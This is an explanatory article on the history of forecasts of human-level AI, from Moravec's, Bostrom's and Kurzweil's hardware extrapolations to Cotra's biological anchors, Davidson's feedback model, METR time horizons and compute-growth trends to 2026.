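Moravec thought that computer performance was doubling every 12 months and saw hints of further acceleration. He still allowed much more time than that rate requires, as he expected home computers to have the power of a brain "before 2030". Starting from 500 MIPS, computers would reach that power by 2030 if their performance doubled about every 22 months.

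The date also depends on how much one is willing to spend on the computer. Moravec used $1,000 because he thought nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do one person's work. When David Villa, another commentator, suggested doing so anyway to prove it was possible, Moravec answered that the project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people believed in it.

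Grace (2015) found the $1,000 limit puzzling. A machine at that price, working 40 hours a week for three years, would cost 16 cents an hour, far less than the cost of any worker it replaced. If its work were worth $50 an hour, a buyer could reasonably pay about $1 million. Raising the limit a thousandfold makes the forecast date earlier by the time ten doublings take, which is more than a decade by Grace's estimate of the price trend.

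### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the early 1970s. In the 2004 retrospective, Moravec describes how both the brain estimate and the expected budget changed:

| Made in | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | not restated | a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
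| 1988 | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The first two dates assumed a national effort on the scale of the Apollo programme or nuclear weapons research. Moravec gave up on such an effort in the 1980s and waited for ordinary computers to become fast enough.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 because he switched from comparing the retina and brain by neuron count to comparing them by volume. This gave a higher figure because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. His forecast date stayed near 2030 because new data showed computing costs falling faster than before. The two large revisions happened to cancel, so the steady date is weaker evidence for his method than it looks.

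### What the 1988 book predicted

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* makes a conditional forecast about hardware. "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century", he wrote, the ten trillion operations a second that a humanlike computer requires would be available "in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010" and "in a $1 ...". Readers disagree about this forecast. In an essay published by MIRI (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of forecasts from biology, parodies Moravec by having an imaginary version of him announce strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts".

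This forecast implies AI in 2010 only if somebody would turn a $10 million supercomputer into an AI as soon as it was fast enough. Moravec thought that computing power was the main obstacle, which gives this reading some support. But other passages of the book point to later dates. One heading puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028, and the text describes robots that will work beside people in half a century, with roughly human-level perception and movement. A 1995 headline in Wired, listed in Elon University's collection of predictions, gives 2040 as Moravec's date for robots as smart as people. Moravec therefore predicted suitable supercomputers by 2010 and humanlike machines between about 2028 and 2040.

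### Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated when the world's fastest supercomputer, regardless of cost, would match the computing power of a human brain. His lower estimate of the brain's power was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. His upper estimate was roughly 10¹⁷, which he got by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest machine of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines.

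Bostrom was more careful than most about the trend. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limits around 2007 and thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Later forecasts would have to start from what physics allows and would be less certain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a higher target and expected faster growth. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by 2019. In *Scientific American*, he wrote that the computing speed a dollar buys had doubled every three years until 1950, then every two, and was now doubling every year. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

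Kurzweil's dates varied by a few years. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004) reproduces a later list, in which $1,000 buys one human brain in 2023 and one cent buys it in 2037. Yearly doubling from 500 MIPS in 1998 also reaches Kurzweil's brain estimate in 2023. The 2037 date requires faster growth, because a 100,000-fold fall in price over 14 years means halving every ten months. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the brain estimate to 10¹⁶. According to Computerwoche, the accompanying dates were 2020 for the $1,000 computer, 2030 for machines that match human intelligence, and 2045 for the "singularity", when technical progress becomes too fast for unaided people to follow.

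| Forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine | Doubling time | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 12 months at the time | before 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower | 10¹⁴ | fastest supercomputer | 12–18 months | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper | 10¹⁷ | fastest supercomputer | 12–18 months | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 12 months and shrinking | 2019 |
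| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | about 12 months | 2020 |

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took up the argument from hardware trends after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. He forecast when human-level AI would arrive, rather than when the hardware for it would, and gave a probability distribution instead of a single year. In a December 2009 blog post, he put the most likely year at 2025 and the average at 2028, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. A distribution suits the problem better because it can account for the software arriving later than the hardware.

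### Who would write the program

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program to be intelligent. Grace describes two extremes. The brain may use simple methods, in which case somebody who tries a few ideas on fast enough hardware will soon succeed. Or it may depend on undiscovered algorithms so important that no realistic amount of hardware can replace them. Grace thinks the truth lies somewhere between, so the arrival of brain-level hardware is an unusually likely time for human-level AI, though not a certain one.

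The forecasters knew about the gap between hardware and software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says that most observers accept the hardware forecast but that software is more controversial. He expected engineers to develop the software largely by studying how the brain works.

Moravec expected trial and error to produce intelligent machines. He argued that evolution had produced intelligence with at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, and that engineers had already repeated much of its work. He expected a commercial robot industry to fund the rest as robots advanced through roughly the stages of animal evolution, matching a lizard's movement and perception by 2010.

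Bostrom also proposed imitating the brain by giving a neural network a suitable initial structure, the brain's learning rules and plenty of sensory input. He thought neuroscientists were not far from knowing those rules. He doubted backpropagation, writing that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". This was the paper's most important mistake, because AlexNet and the language models that followed learned by backpropagation. Their designers took little from neuroscience beyond the general idea of a network.

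In 1998, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips. With 256 of them, a desktop computer would gain about 3 million MIPS for less than $6,000, which it could also use for tasks other than chess. Human-level AI would then be "merely" a matter of programming. If his guess was right, the hardware that Moravec's forecast called for cost about $200,000 at the time, but nobody knew what program to run on it.

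### Did the hardware arrive on time?

The supercomputer forecasts held up well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations a second, which met the *Mind Children* forecast for a $10 million machine several years early. By November 2006 the fastest supercomputer had reached 280 trillion FLOP per second, which put it past Bostrom's lower threshold within the years he predicted. Summit, an American supercomputer, reached his upper threshold, 10¹⁷, in 2018.

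Weird Things' *looking for a ghost in the machine* (2009) pointed out that supercomputers had passed Bostrom's lower threshold of 100 trillion operations years before, and objected to the idea that a new intellect would "wake up" once the hardware was fast enough. No AI appeared when they passed it, which counts against anyone who thought hardware was sufficient. Bostrom had not said that it was, and hardly anyone was using those supercomputers for AI.

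Progress in cheap computers is harder to judge because it depends on which kind one counts. Grace reports that by 2009 Moravec thought cost reductions had slowed and estimated that a typical home computer ran at 10,000 MIPS. That is 20 times the 500 MIPS of 1998, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half years. Yearly doubling would have given about a million MIPS. Moravec now expected to wait another 20 to 30 years.

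Grace found no such slowdown in the cheapest computing power on sale. In 2015 a billion FLOP per second cost about $3, while extending Moravec's 1997 graph gives about $1. A factor of three is a small error after 17 years. Both findings can be true because most of the gains since 2004 had come from parallel hardware.

Later graphics cards continued the trend. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, released in 2017 for $699, could perform about 11 trillion FLOP per second, and the RTX 3080, released in 2020 at the same price, about 30 trillion. Grace converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to 30 trillion FLOP per second. By that measure, graphics cards met his 1988 target in 2017, 13 years before the forecast date of 2030, and his 1998 target early in the 2020s, as predicted. These speeds are maximums for parallel work such as neural networks, and the prices exclude the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's forecast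 for 2020 was too optimistic by a factor of more than 200.

### What the forecasts left out

In 2015 Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour to run, and that it had probably become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker around 2009. Grace wrote that if the estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution", but no such revolution was happening.

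Other estimates of the brain's computation could explain this away. Kurzweil's estimate put the cost at $1,000 an hour. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain in detail would take between 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, for a network of simplified neurons, and 10²⁵, for one that includes the chemistry inside them. At 2015 prices, these simulations would have cost between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour. Because the range is so wide, someone who believes that hardware is decisive can always argue that there is not yet enough of it.

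The forecasts also covered only the computing power needed to run a finished program. At Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second, training GPT-3 would take almost a century. Moravec had foreseen part of this in 1998, when he wrote that manufacturers might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the computers inside the robots, then copy the results into every machine. Such a supercomputer could train GPT-3 in about five weeks. But his forecast date did not depend on when one would be available, or on whether there would be enough training data.

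Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls Moravec's 1988 forecast of ten trillion operations for about $1,000 "remarkably accurate". He also asks whether Moravec most underweighted training data, better algorithms, the willingness to spend or something else, and whether training compute would now be a better basis for forecasts than the retina.

In April 2026, Moravec, then 77 and long retired from public life, gave an interview using questions written by Gwern, who expected New York magazine to publish it. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Moravec thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted and will not take much longer. He attributes some of his foresight to luck.

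Moravec admits that he made one large mistake in expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities. In 1998 he told Sandberg that more specialized designs seemed much better than neural networks for robots. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec thought the networks merely copied the outward form of a brain that nobody understood, and ChatGPT's fluency later surprised him.

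Abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec had forecast. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Language models could hold a conversation while most robots, as Gwern notes, were still confined to factories. Moravec told the interviewer that his current robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s.

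## Forecasts from training compute since 2018

Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the falling price of computation to predict the year when a cheap computer would match a brain. Since about 2018, forecasters have instead tracked the total compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown much faster than chips have improved.

### Spending on training runs

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase.

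"AI and Compute" counts a network's operations directly if a publication described the network in enough detail. Otherwise it multiplies the number of processors by their maximum speed and the training time, usually assuming that they ran at a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the two methods give results that differ by less than 10%.

Amodei and Hernandez credited most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight graphics processors, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost only a few million dollars and the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

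Growth continued, but more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these two increases would multiply compute by 5.2 a year, close to the measured growth. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

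Part of the extra cost comes from longer training runs rather than more chips. Epoch AI finds that the length of the leading training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake them. On current trends, training runs will reach that limit around 2027.

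### Effective compute

Better methods also let a laboratory get more out of the same number of operations. Forecasters combine the three sources of growth in one formula:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain

The yearly growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data cut the compute needed to develop an equally capable model by a factor of three each year. Physical compute grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about 15-fold.

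The algorithmic gain is the hardest of the three to measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later image classifiers and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

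The factor of 44 depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It was almost as accurate after 62 passes through its training data as after all 90, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The rate also varied between tasks. In translation, the compute needed for a given quality fell 61-fold in three years.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the two trends. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold by 2018 and image classifiers had become 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They thought this estimate was probably too low, because their method counts efficiency gains only after some system has reached a given level of performance, which leaves out AlexNet's own advance.

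### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk, used effective compute to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has six steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a brain performs each second, and how much an AI would need to do similar work.
2. Convert this into the compute needed for training, using six different comparisons with biology, or "anchors".
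3. Combine the anchors into a weighted probability distribution for the compute required with the methods of 2020.
4. Lower the requirement every year to allow for better algorithms.
5. Project spending on the largest training run and the price of computation, which together give the largest run that anyone could afford in each year.
6. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that this run would meet.

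| Anchor | What determines the training compute |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32 |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network as powerful as a brain, judged on tasks that take seconds |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network, judged on tasks of intermediate length |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same network, judged on tasks that take up to years |
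| Genome | a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes |
| Evolution | all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. At Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds. Training GPT-3 had already taken about three times that many. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. One reason to raise the figure is that machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

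Cotra gave most weight to the three neural network anchors. They estimate training compute by multiplying the network's computation per second by the number of training examples and by the horizon, which is the time it takes to tell how well the network did. Suppose a network performs Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second and needs ten trillion examples. Training takes 10²⁷ FLOP if each example takes a second, 3.6 × 10³⁰ if each takes an hour, and 3 × 10³⁴ if each takes a year. The choice of horizon therefore affects the estimate far more than most disagreements about the brain's speed do.

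Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. Cotra kept Moravec's two main assumptions, that the computation needed for intelligence can be estimated from the brain and that trends in computing will continue. But Cotra counted the computation needed to train a mind, not just to run one, and allowed for growth in the training budget.

For algorithmic progress, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. Solvers for integer programs had shown a similar trend, and a colleague's reading of Grace's 2013 survey suggested 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate of about 30% a year, or a halving of the requirement every 32 months, because the measured tasks were narrow and researchers could work directly on improving their scores. They couldn't do that for transformative AI, since no such system existed to measure. Cotra reported having "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic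 progress" of all the main parts of the model.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up research before transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this speedup in 2023. In his model, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can perform, weighted by economic value. Going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them takes another factor of 10,000. As AI takes over research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks.

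The strength of this loop depends on the returns to research. In the interactive version of the model, each doubling of research input doubles software efficiency 1.25 times. If inputs grow 2.4-fold in a year, software becomes about 2.4^1.25 = 3 times as efficient. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips. If each doubling of research input then yields more than one doubling of efficiency, each efficiency doubling comes sooner than the last, unless another input, such as compute for experiments, runs short.

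Hanson had asked Moravec for this kind of formula in 1998. With Davidson's settings, AI could automate the whole economy around 2040, about three years after it could automate 20% of tasks.

### How the growth assumptions fared

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these assumptions with later data, using a check that John Crox published in 2025. The two models assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.0. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but they didn't account for longer training runs, and they assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, compared with a measured 200%.

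Crox's own article gives a wider gap, 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's original settings against about 12-fold. Alexander describes the models as having to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase. At a constant rate, the time this takes from 2020 is 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth):

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Basis | Years for a trillionfold increase | Year reached |
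|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's settings, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | both models, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's figures, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 15-fold | Epoch AI's latest figures | 10 | 2030 |

This is only a rough guide, because growth slows in later years in both models. But it shows why the growth rate mattered more than the anchors. At 10.7-fold annual growth, an anchor a thousand times too high delays the forecast date by less than three years.

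Algorithmic progress explains about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's caution caused only part of that error. Hernandez and Brown's halving time corresponds to 68% a year, so using it unchanged would have closed about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%. The rest came from relying on image classifiers. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, while methods for the largest models were advancing faster. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest algorithmic gains grow with compute. That finding also means that the factors in the formula are not independent, since a laboratory that stops buying chips also loses some of the algorithmic gain.

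Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030, and concludes that one badly estimated parameter can ruin a forecast. Crox's article only partly supports this. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The average over a range of scenarios was 2030. The 2.5% is a judgement based on little data, so the forecast's agreement with current expectations supports the model less than it appears to.

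Two earlier critics had come close to finding the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended mainly on Moore's law continuing, and mentioned in passing how little evidence supported the figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, expected faster algorithmic progress and objected that the model used single values where it needed ranges. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040.

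### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021, in the same dialogue that parodies Moravec. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, and that forecasters can plot only the first. He also thought that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for a comparison to help. His analogy was that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which computers can draw that much power.

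McCarthy had made much the same argument against Moravec, but Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion about timing. If existing methods could not succeed before 2050, he expected researchers to find better ones sooner. He also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead, as Cotra's median did.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra had not assumed current methods would be the ones to succeed. He read the model as estimating when a known brute-force route would become affordable. Somebody may find a cheaper route earlier, so the result is a loose upper limit on the date. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's forecasts supported the method, because they looked much better than the common view that AI was nowhere near.

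Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument that the forecast is an upper limit, and answered that it holds only if the brute-force route works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design probably could work. Much larger models with related designs have since become far more capable, so Karnofsky has been right on this point so far. But reading the forecast as an upper limit makes it less useful, because a limit of 2050 does not help someone decide whether to prepare for 2030.

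In 2026, Alexander concluded that progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, and that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared. Yudkowsky's broader claim that AI would arrive well before 2050, by one route or another, looked right to Alexander. He counted only one important change in the trend since 2020, around 2024, when laboratories began letting models compute for longer before answering.

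A reply to Alexander argued that this change was exactly the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had meant. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. A commenter answered that longer computation on each question soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace years of growth in training compute. Both points can be true, because training compute remained the main trend but was no longer a complete measure of what a model could do.

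The reply also criticised how Cotra combined estimates. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is only slightly wrong. If five factors are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the typical error of the product is 2^√5, or less than fivefold. The method fails if one factor is irrelevant to the answer. The evolution anchor consists almost entirely of computation by nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little bearing on how to train an AI. Alexander argues in defence that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a middle one barely changes the forecast. This supports the forecast date, but it also means that most of the anchors had little effect on it.

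In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed another objection, this one from the reader David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had judged AI to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they cannot measure the state of algorithms in 2020.

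### Forecasts that start from current AI systems

Newer forecasts start from what AI systems can already do and estimate how much progress remains. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and records how long the same tasks take human experts. A system's time horizon is the time experts need for tasks that the system completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

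*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, extends this trend until AI can do all of a leading laboratory's programming. The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI's contribution to research. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median date of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and data shortages. Kokotajlo's median was 2030.

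With median settings, the group's previous model forecast that AI would surpass the best programmers in 2027, compared with the end of 2031 in the new model. About two years of the five-year difference came from expecting less help from AI before that point. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and accounting for the compute that researchers need for experiments added about another.

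The result also depends on whether the doubling time of the time horizon stays constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect each doubling to be easier than the last, because a system that surpasses people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. With a constant doubling time and Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the forecast date for full automation of programming moves five years later, to 2034.

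Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if compute stops growing so fast. Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E. Ideas also become harder to find as A rises, so the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where λ and β are positive constants.
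3. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, the growth rate of A is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If C and E grow at the same rate, so does the time horizon, up to a constant factor. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Suppose a system can complete one-hour tasks. Reaching tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings in task length. At seven months per doubling, that takes 4.3 years. If the growth rate of compute halves at the start, it takes 8.6 years.

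The fourth step assumes that the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods. After accounting for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, although the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. Results from two families are limited evidence for a forecast that extends to the 2030s.

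OpenAI's own projections have compute growth slowing from about 2028. Under the formula, this slowdown means that AI completes month-long tasks half of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. It completes them 80% of the time seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Higher milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

The main weakness is the second step, which treats compute as the only input to research. This is a stronger version of Moravec's view that computing power sets the pace of AI progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add the number of researchers to the formula. If labour matters and AI can supply it, progress could speed up even with a fixed stock of chips, as in Davidson's model. The main version rules this out by assumption, so it cannot show whether AI research would slow down if compute growth did.

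Growth in compute has not yet slowed at the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The supply of chips grows more slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 to December 2027, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

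A laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if the laboratory takes a larger share of the total. If its computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, a share of 10% reaches 100% in about five years. Epoch AI expects that growth at the top laboratories could slow to the pace of chip production within a few years, unless production speeds up. Faster production would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, the figure Amodei and Hernandez gave in 2018 for all the world's hardware.
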